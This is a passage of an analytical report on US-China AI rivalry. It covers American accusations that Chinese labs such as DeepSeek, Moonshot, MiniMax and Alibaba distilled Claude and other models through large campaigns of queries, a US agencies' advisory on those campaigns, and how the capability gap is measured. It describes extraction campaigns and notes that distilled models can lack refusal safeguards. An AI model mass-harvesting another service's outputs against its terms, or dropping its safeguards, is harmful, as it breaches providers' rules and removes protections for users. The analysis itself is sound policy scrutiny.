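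Chinese commentators have turned the argument about legal power against the United States, asking why anyone should trust American AI if Washington can compel access to it. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* surveys their response to an early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over safeguards that limit the use of Anthropic's AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation previously applied only to firms from countries it considers adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

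Those who point to a contradiction in American policy have an obvious interest in making it look chaotic, but the Atlantic Council's analysis accepts that the contradiction is real. For a hospital in Brazil, American and Chinese developers both answer to a foreign government. American AI companies also sell openly to their own armed forces, so selling to the military cannot be enough to make a company an arm of the state.

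The American and Chinese systems differ more in what a company can do when it disagrees with the government. Anthropic argued with the Pentagon in public and took it to court. Tanner points out that American companies have often gone to federal court to challenge intelligence agencies' requests for information and the secrecy rules attached to them, while the Chinese law provides no such procedure. No Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have sued an intelligence agency over a demand for help. That may be because the agencies make few demands or because the companies comply with all of them, and the secrecy rule in Article 7 makes it very hard for an outsider to tell which.

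## The accusation of copying American models

A Chinese developer that trains on the output of an American model usually has to get that output from the American company's own service, which keeps records. The accusation of copying therefore rests on better evidence than most claims about what Chinese companies do for their government. But the American companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the records.

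### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants a small model to get better at arithmetic. It sends a strong model this question: "A shop raises a £40 price by 25 per cent, then cuts the new price by 20 per cent. What is the final price?" The strong model returns this answer: "A quarter of 40 is 10, so the price rises to £50. A fifth of 50 is 10, so it falls back to £40." The developer saves the question and answer as a training pair.

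The small model then predicts the answer piece by piece. If it gives "£50" a probability of 0.1 where the strong model wrote it, the training software computes a large error (the negative natural logarithm of 0.1, about 2.3) and adjusts the weights to make "£50" more likely there. At a probability of 0.6, the error is about 0.5. The small model learns almost nothing from one pair, but training on thousands of pairs on different problems can teach it to work through the intermediate steps.

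In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using answers from OpenAI's o1 model to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to a Reuters investigation carried by NDTV.

"Knowledge distillation" had a narrower meaning when Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the term in 2015. Their small model learned from the probabilities that the large model assigned to all possible outputs, which contain more information than the finished text. Developers today mostly train on a stronger model's text alone, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" describes this practice better. Developers can also have the stronger model write practice problems or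 grade the small model's attempts at them.

In distillation, the small model learns only from the strong model's answers to the developer's prompts. The developer does not get the strong model's weights, design or training code, and still needs chips and a decent model to start from. Even the White House memo that condemned the practice in April 2026 says the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted by Asia Times.

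Anthropic and OpenAI warn that distilled models often lack the original model's safeguards. This is plausible, because a developer who collects only helpful answers doesn't teach the small model when to refuse. But the developer can add refusal training separately. US agencies accuse Z.ai of large-scale distillation, yet its GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests in CAISI's test.

Distillation is legal in itself, and developers in many countries use it. Restrictions on it come mainly from contracts. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing system without permission. Whether breaching those terms is also theft of intellectual property is a separate legal question. Osmonbekov (2026) points out that existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation. Press reports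 sometimes confuse a breach of terms with a breach of law. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of violating "corporate law", when Anthropic had cited its terms of service and regional restrictions.

In *The Distillation Panic*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" for a similar reason. He argues that it lumps together a training method that every laboratory uses and abusive ways of getting access to a model. The distinction matters in practice because a law against distillation itself would also apply to American developers.

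### From a company's complaint to a government finding

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and investigated with its partner Microsoft. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP. According to the Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, and cited activity by accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. In response, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called this "part of the CCP's playbook", although OpenAI had described conduct by DeepSeek.

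Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the company American politicians mention most, accounted for about 1 per cent of the total.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, while DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, write out step-by-step reasoning, and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity.

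Anthropic is the company best placed to make these specific claims, but it also used them to defend export controls, which it already supported. It argued that Chinese progress does not prove the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on American models. It also argued that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Both points could be right, but they depend on how much the Chinese companies gained from Claude, and the number of exchanges does not measure that.

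The government took up the complaint in April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models, require a public list of them and permit sanctions. The vote was unanimous, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). Listing would depend on a company's conduct, though the bill covers only foreign companies.

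On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, issued a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities "principally based in China". Defense One (2026) noted that the memo did not name any company. The Next Web reported that it accused "China" of theft, conflating the entities with the country. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named in February.

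In a memo reported in June, the White House told senior officials, including the director of the NSA, to work with companies to prevent the theft or copying of advanced models, according to Government Executive (2026).

Anthropic made its largest accusation that month. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a letter dated 10 June to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee. In it, Anthropic alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. That daily average is more than four times the total that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek. The term "distillation attack" also covers much smaller campaigns, such as one of 100,000 queries that Google had reported, according to Lawfare.

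Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July led to the first explicit threat of punishment. In a post reproduced by PC Watch, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese firms' covert distillation amounted to theft, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His threat did not extend to distillation that fell short of theft.

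The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on 8 September. Anthropic had already accused four of the six companies it names, and the agencies added StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies cannot have relied on Anthropic alone, since they also list models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. But their entries on the six companies do not separate what the agencies found themselves from what American companies told them.

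OpenAI and Anthropic have spent billions of dollars developing models that they charge for, so free Chinese models threaten their business. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a source close to the Trump administration who said leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. As with OpenAI's 2025 statement to the House committee, this commercial interest is a reason to check the claims of copying independently, but it does not make them false.

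### What the advisory says about each company

The table lists the advisory's entries beside Anthropic's published numbers. The Z.ai entry follows the summary in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

| Company | Period in the advisory | American models listed | Chinese models said to have benefited | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
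|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 | R1 and V3 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 | Kimi K2 and K3 | Over 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | 4, two without version numbers | Qwen family | Over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | 6 | M2 | Over 13 million |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 9 | Step 4 | None given |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | 2 | Not specified | None given |

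DeepSeek and Moonshot each have their own section, while the other four share one. The amount of detail does not match the size of the alleged campaigns. Alibaba, with by far the largest number of exchanges, gets one sentence in the shared section, and that sentence concerns late 2025, not the campaign that Anthropic reported in June 2026. Z.ai's entry is also short, but it is the only one that gives a volume for its company, "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word).

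The entry for MiniMax mixes different kinds of conduct. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the company distilled several models and that its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to write and check software. Using the assistant without permission may break Anthropic's access rules, but asking it to fix a bug is not training a rival model.

Moonshot's list should have been checked before publication. It names one model twice, since "Nano Banana" is the popular name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose output Moonshot could have trained on without an OpenAI account. It also includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that could have been of little use to a laboratory in 2025. These problems do not clear Moonshot, because the list also contains some of the best closed models of the time.

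### The dates do not fit

The entry for DeepSeek has a more serious problem. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the company distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3, and some did not exist by mid-2025.

| Month | DeepSeek releases | Releases of American models on the agencies' list |
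|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| March 2025 | Updated V3 | |
| May 2025 | Updated R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | V3.2, experimental version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before the original R1. The listed "GPT-4 Mini" may be a mistake for GPT-4o mini, which came out in 2024. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025, so DeepSeek could not have distilled them in the stated period unless it had access before their release, which the agencies do not allege.

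The most likely explanation is careless dating. The list is possible if "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2 and the campaign continued into late 2025. But most of the list would then concern updates released after the original R1. For the original R1, the agencies' list adds at most three names to what OpenAI had alleged more than a year earlier.

MiniMax's entry is also puzzling, though less so. The agencies say the company used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro's release in November. The claim makes sense if "improve" refers to a later version of M2.

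The claim about Kimi K3 could be true, but Moonshot would have had little time to use data from Fable. Freifeld reports that Anthropic switched off Fable, then one of its latest models, worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June 2026. Moonshot launched K3 about five weeks later. If Moonshot collected the data before the shutdown, it probably used it in the last stages of training, after building most of the model by other means.

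### Whether distillation is the "core"

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work. A large campaign shows that a company considered the data worth having, but not how good its model would have been without the data.

If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained 5,000 tokens, a generous guess, they would total 750 million tokens, or about 0.005 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek said it trained V3. The same guess gives 65 billion tokens for MiniMax. Either amount could still matter a great deal, because developers use small, carefully chosen sets of examples late in training to teach a model how to reason or use tools.

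A better test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American output and once without, and compare the results. The agencies offer no such comparison. A Just Security article acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. This acknowledgment is more credible because the article favors sanctions on the laboratories. The advisory has since added names and dates, but no evidence of how important distillation was to any of them.

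The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The number is a poor guide to what the model cost, but DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The omission therefore does not show that DeepSeek was hiding distillation.

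Mahmood told the House committee in April that Chinese AI development is "largely founded" on distilling American models, but said later in the same testimony that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds it up. The second statement is better supported. In defense of the first, Mahmood argues that the best Chinese models stay a few months behind the best American ones, and that independent innovation would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But published research, staff moving between companies, or a lasting shortage of chips could also produce a steady gap.

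Some of the sources in Mahmood's testimony also depend on one another, and several citations can be traced back to OpenAI's account. The testimony cites the House committee's 2025 report, which relied partly on OpenAI, and says "independent reporting" has corroborated the charge. The two articles it cites for this are about OpenAI's own investigation and a White House adviser's belief that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI. The testimony also estimates that DeepSeek's researchers made only a few thousand samples in their original campaign, which would be a small core for a large model.

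People with technical knowledge disagree about how much distillation matters, and not always along national lines. According to Uren, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away the performance of Kimi K3, although his company has complained loudly about the practice. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from leading models gives a new model an efficient start in learning to reason, but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

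Companies probably differ in how much they rely on distillation. According to the blog Interconnected, an end to distillation would temporarily set back some laboratories, and would hurt independent start-ups more than large technology companies that have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos. Alibaba does not fit this pattern neatly, because it is a large company accused of the largest distillation campaign. But if the blog is broadly right, a statement about "the China-based AI sector" would overstate ByteDance's reliance on distillation even if it were accurate for MiniMax.

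### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November 2026 Reuters published a review, also carried by NDTV, of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence is especially useful because most of it comes from the people doing the distilling rather than from their American competitors.

The documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model to organise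 such teams. Other companies have written software to automate distillation.

The review supports a broader claim than the advisory does, since Meituan and the university are not among the agencies' six companies. But the claim is also weaker, because researchers who name their American teacher model in a published paper are not hiding what they did, and a project with 10,750 examples is far smaller than a campaign with millions of exchanges. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

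Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side had a reason to prefer its own answer, and neither gave figures that would settle the question.

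The documents are more informative about the government's role. Reuters found that Chinese policy encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, including in a manufacturing plan that eight agencies issued in January 2026. The documents do not instruct companies to distil American models. One source said that developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their output begins. This is consistent with the advisory's judgement that Beijing probably knew about the practice, but less so with Beijing having ordered it, since companies following an order would have little need to ask whether it was allowed.

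### The Chinese reply and American distillation

Chinese officials have given different answers in public and in private. On 27 July 2026, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies have distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The spokesperson also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them.

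Mahmood used much the same fact, the short gap between releases, to argue the opposite, but the gap does not settle the matter. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a developer can start collecting new data quickly. It is also unfair to say that there is no evidence, because Anthropic has published counts and Chinese researchers have described the practice in their own papers.

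In talks with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu that same month, Chinese regulators were less categorical. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. The six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026).

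The charge of a double standard has some substance. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. The advisory mentions xAI only as a victim, whose Grok models Chinese companies allegedly distilled. Musk's admission shows that an American company did the same kind of thing to a competitor, though not that it did so on the scale alleged against Alibaba.

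Other American examples are less comparable. According to Asia Times, Thinking Machines Lab said in July that it had used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its Inkling model. This is distillation in the everyday sense, but Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic restricts access to Claude. Michigan Public says that copying "can go both ways", but its example, Anysphere's Kimi-based coding model, also started from published weights.

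Published weights also make the influence of American models harder to trace. Just Security cites an analysis suggesting that capabilities taken by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through open-weight models and published techniques. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert expects developers to use open models as teachers more and more. A Chinese start-up that trains on Kimi's output may benefit indirectly from Claude without having had an Anthropic account or broken any agreement with the company.

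## How far behind the companies are, and how the gap is measured

In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP relayed an unnamed executive's estimate that China was three months behind the United States in AI. A year later Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one on public leaderboards, according to Caixin Global (2026). Within weeks CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

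These figures were produced in different ways, so they do not show that China caught up and then dropped back. The executive gave an opinion, Stanford compared scores, and CAISI compared dates and included some tests that developers cannot see in advance.

### Percentages and months

A percentage gap can mislead because its size depends on where the scale starts. Popular leaderboards often rate models from the results of head-to-head contests, as chess federations rate players. If the leader has 1,500 points and the runner-up 1,460, the gap is 2.7 per cent, and the leader should win about 56 per cent of their contests. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent, but the leader should still win about 56 per cent of the contests.

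Other percentages come from different scales. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and from 10 to 15 per cent over the preceding year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Stanford's scale had shown 2.7 per cent six months earlier, so 3 per cent cannot be a record low on that scale.

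Measuring the gap in months makes it easier to picture, but the result depends heavily on when companies release models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 153.5. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scores 149.9, about the level GPT-5 reached eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same month, scores 151.6. Because that is higher than GPT-5's score, Kimi K2.6 is compared with Gemini 3 Pro instead, and the lag drops to five months. The two Chinese models' scores differ by less than two points, and the margin of error on each is several times wider than that difference.

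A gap can also grow in points while it stays the same in months. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A company that stays seven months behind would trail by 3.5 points at the slower pace and by about 8 at the faster one.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The executive's three-month figure is shorter than any gap Epoch found in that period.

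### How CAISI calculates a lag

CAISI adapts item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates at the same time students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

1. CAISI runs the models on the tasks, with controlled token budgets and the same supporting software, and records the results.
2. It gives each model an ability score A and each task a difficulty score D on a single scale, choosing the values that best fit the results. The predicted chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400)).
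3. It gives equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and to each benchmark within a domain.
4. It plots ability against release date, draws one trend line for the best American models and one for the best Chinese models, and estimates how much earlier the American models reached a given level.

On this scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a 200-point increase multiplies them by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. When a model's ability A equals a task's difficulty D, the odds are 1 to 1, so the model solves such tasks half the time. A model 200 points lower has odds of 1 to 3.2, so it solves about 24 per cent of them.

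CAISI gave Anthropic's Opus 4.6 a score of 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, each with a margin of just under 30 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, but an easy benchmark can make the two models look nearly equal. The formula predicts that V4 Pro will solve 7 per cent of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and 88 per cent of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 99 per cent of the time.

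The method's main weakness is that it reduces a model to a single number. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking may get the same score as one that is mediocre at both. CAISI also chose to weight the domains equally, but a company that wants help with science would weight them differently from an intelligence agency.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

The table gives most of CAISI's results for V4 Pro, as percentages of tasks solved. Two other mathematics tests had similar results to the one shown.

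| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another programming language | Private | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
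| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | Public | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |

V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on most of the science and mathematics benchmarks. Its low overall score comes largely from the first three rows. Two of those benchmarks carry a lot of weight because each was the evaluation's only test in its domain, CTF-Archive-Diamond in cybersecurity and ARC-AGI-2 in abstract reasoning. Three mathematics tests, by contrast, shared the weight of one domain.

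CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability that did not cost much more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. By contrast, in September 2025 CAISI had found an American model cheaper than DeepSeek's V3.1.

### Whether private tests are fair

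In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and that developers cannot train on questions they have never seen.

The obvious objection is that outsiders cannot inspect a private test either. They have to trust that the tasks are sensible and that the software around them suits every model equally. CAISI built PortBench itself and, when it published the V4 Pro results, had yet to release a detailed description. It also belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that the gap has stayed roughly constant on an independent index, while CAISI's chart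 appears to show it widening. (CAISI's text says only that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months.)

Secrecy does not explain the result, although it is reasonable to suspect that it does. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on the public hacking challenges, a wider gap than on either test with hidden questions. An outside foundation runs ARC-AGI-2. The agency probably would not have published the cost comparison if it were set on embarrassing DeepSeek.

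Developers outside China also prepare for public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls mild tuning to benchmarks the industry standard and says many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. The article describes GLM-5.3 as probably a narrower model than its American rivals, but regards Z.ai's published scores as genuine. If American scores are inflated too, private tests should lower scores on both sides and would not necessarily widen the gap.

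The gap did not widen on one private test in July. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results on office tasks such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files, all of them unpublished. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1,574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,501. So a Chinese model can do very well on tasks it has never seen. But Kimi K3 was slow, taking nearly an hour per task, and cost more to run than Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

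### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

The sharpest disagreement about the gap was over Kimi K3, which appeared in July 2026. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world on its general index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 19 on which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that the best Chinese models lag by six to eight months.

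A week after Kimi K3's launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found the model's hacking skills "significantly below" those of the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
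| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | Not given | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack it can build. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 earned its 32 per cent entirely from lesser steps. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the 76 per cent figure but does not name the American models it is based on.

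The network attack test uses a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI still conclude from K3's one success that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it has access. The simulation had no human defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so real networks would be harder.

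Kimi K3 looks much less far behind when compared with more ordinary American models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent and Opus 4.8 at 38 per cent on ExploitBench. The two sets of results may not be strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other. But K3 seems to have been slightly behind American models that were already on sale, and very far behind a few of the strongest.

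UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models. This is the right way to find out what American developers can build, but it doesn't show how useful each model would be to a criminal. The public versions of the American models have those safeguards on, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The Decoder suggests that the American safeguards may also explain K3's weakness at hacking, because they would have kept advanced attack techniques out of any answers Moonshot copied.

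A November test by the Israeli security firm A Security had the opposite result. The firm planted 14 flaws in newly built web applications and ran its own hacking system with each of seven models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86 per cent, a difference of one flaw (13 against 12). The firm did not test any Anthropic models, and finding a planted flaw is easier than building an attack on Chrome. DeepSeek had a larger advantage on price, at $0.81 per flaw compared with at least $9.54 for the American models.

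### Which Chinese companies are close

"China is eight months behind" describes the best Chinese model at the time, and the company that makes that model keeps changing. In November 2025 it was Moonshot, whose Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, according to CAISI. Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93 per cent against 92), but solved 40 per cent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-5. DeepSeek took the lead with V4 Pro in April 2026, followed by Z.ai with GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot again with Kimi K3 in July.

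CAISI saw "growing depth" in the Chinese sector as early as Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch's index supports this. In April 2026 the best models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai scored within two points of one another (151.6, 150.2 and 149.9), while GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. Restricting any one of these companies would therefore have done little to widen the gap between the US and China, because another company had a model that was almost as good. This is a better argument for treating Chinese developers as a group than most arguments based on their conduct.

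The measured gap applies only to the leading companies. Results for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai cannot show how far behind iFlytek, SenseTime or Huawei is. A national gap is by definition the leader's gap, so every other Chinese company is at least as far behind.

### Estimates up to December 2026

The summer estimates mostly showed the gap closing. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, and put the lag for hacking alone at four months. UK AISI estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 points on Artificial Analysis' general index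 in August, three points behind Claude Opus 5.

By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen from third to ninth place, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47.

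Artificial Analysis changed its method between the two measurements, so the earlier gap of three points and the later gap of 18 are not directly comparable. Moonshot's newer model appears to score 13 points less than its older one, which is hard to believe. Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, and better American models account for the rest of the increase, but no one can separate the two effects using the published scores.

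Even the current score gap is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. It also reported that the model had reached an American model's level on a different index within 93 days.

| Date | Estimate by | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Unnamed executive | Not stated | 3 months |
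| April 2026 | Stanford, in Caixin Global | Best models on public leaderboards | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models | 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight and closed models | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models and the best models | 3–6 months |
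| November 2026 | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one US model | 93 days |

Most of the estimates given in months fall between three and eight. Tom's Hardware also forecasts that the gap may be nine months if American companies succeed in blocking distillation. All these figures concern models that testers could use, and companies on both sides may have better models they have not released.

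### Chips

The gap in computing power is far larger. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million B300s in 2026, while Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000. The B300 is an advanced Nvidia chip, and the estimate converts other chips into the number of B300s with the same computing capacity. By these figures, American output is between 43 and 111 times Huawei's.

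Quality accounts for part of the difference. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The ratio depends on the measure. According to specifications in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT, but has only twice the memory and moves data about five times as fast.

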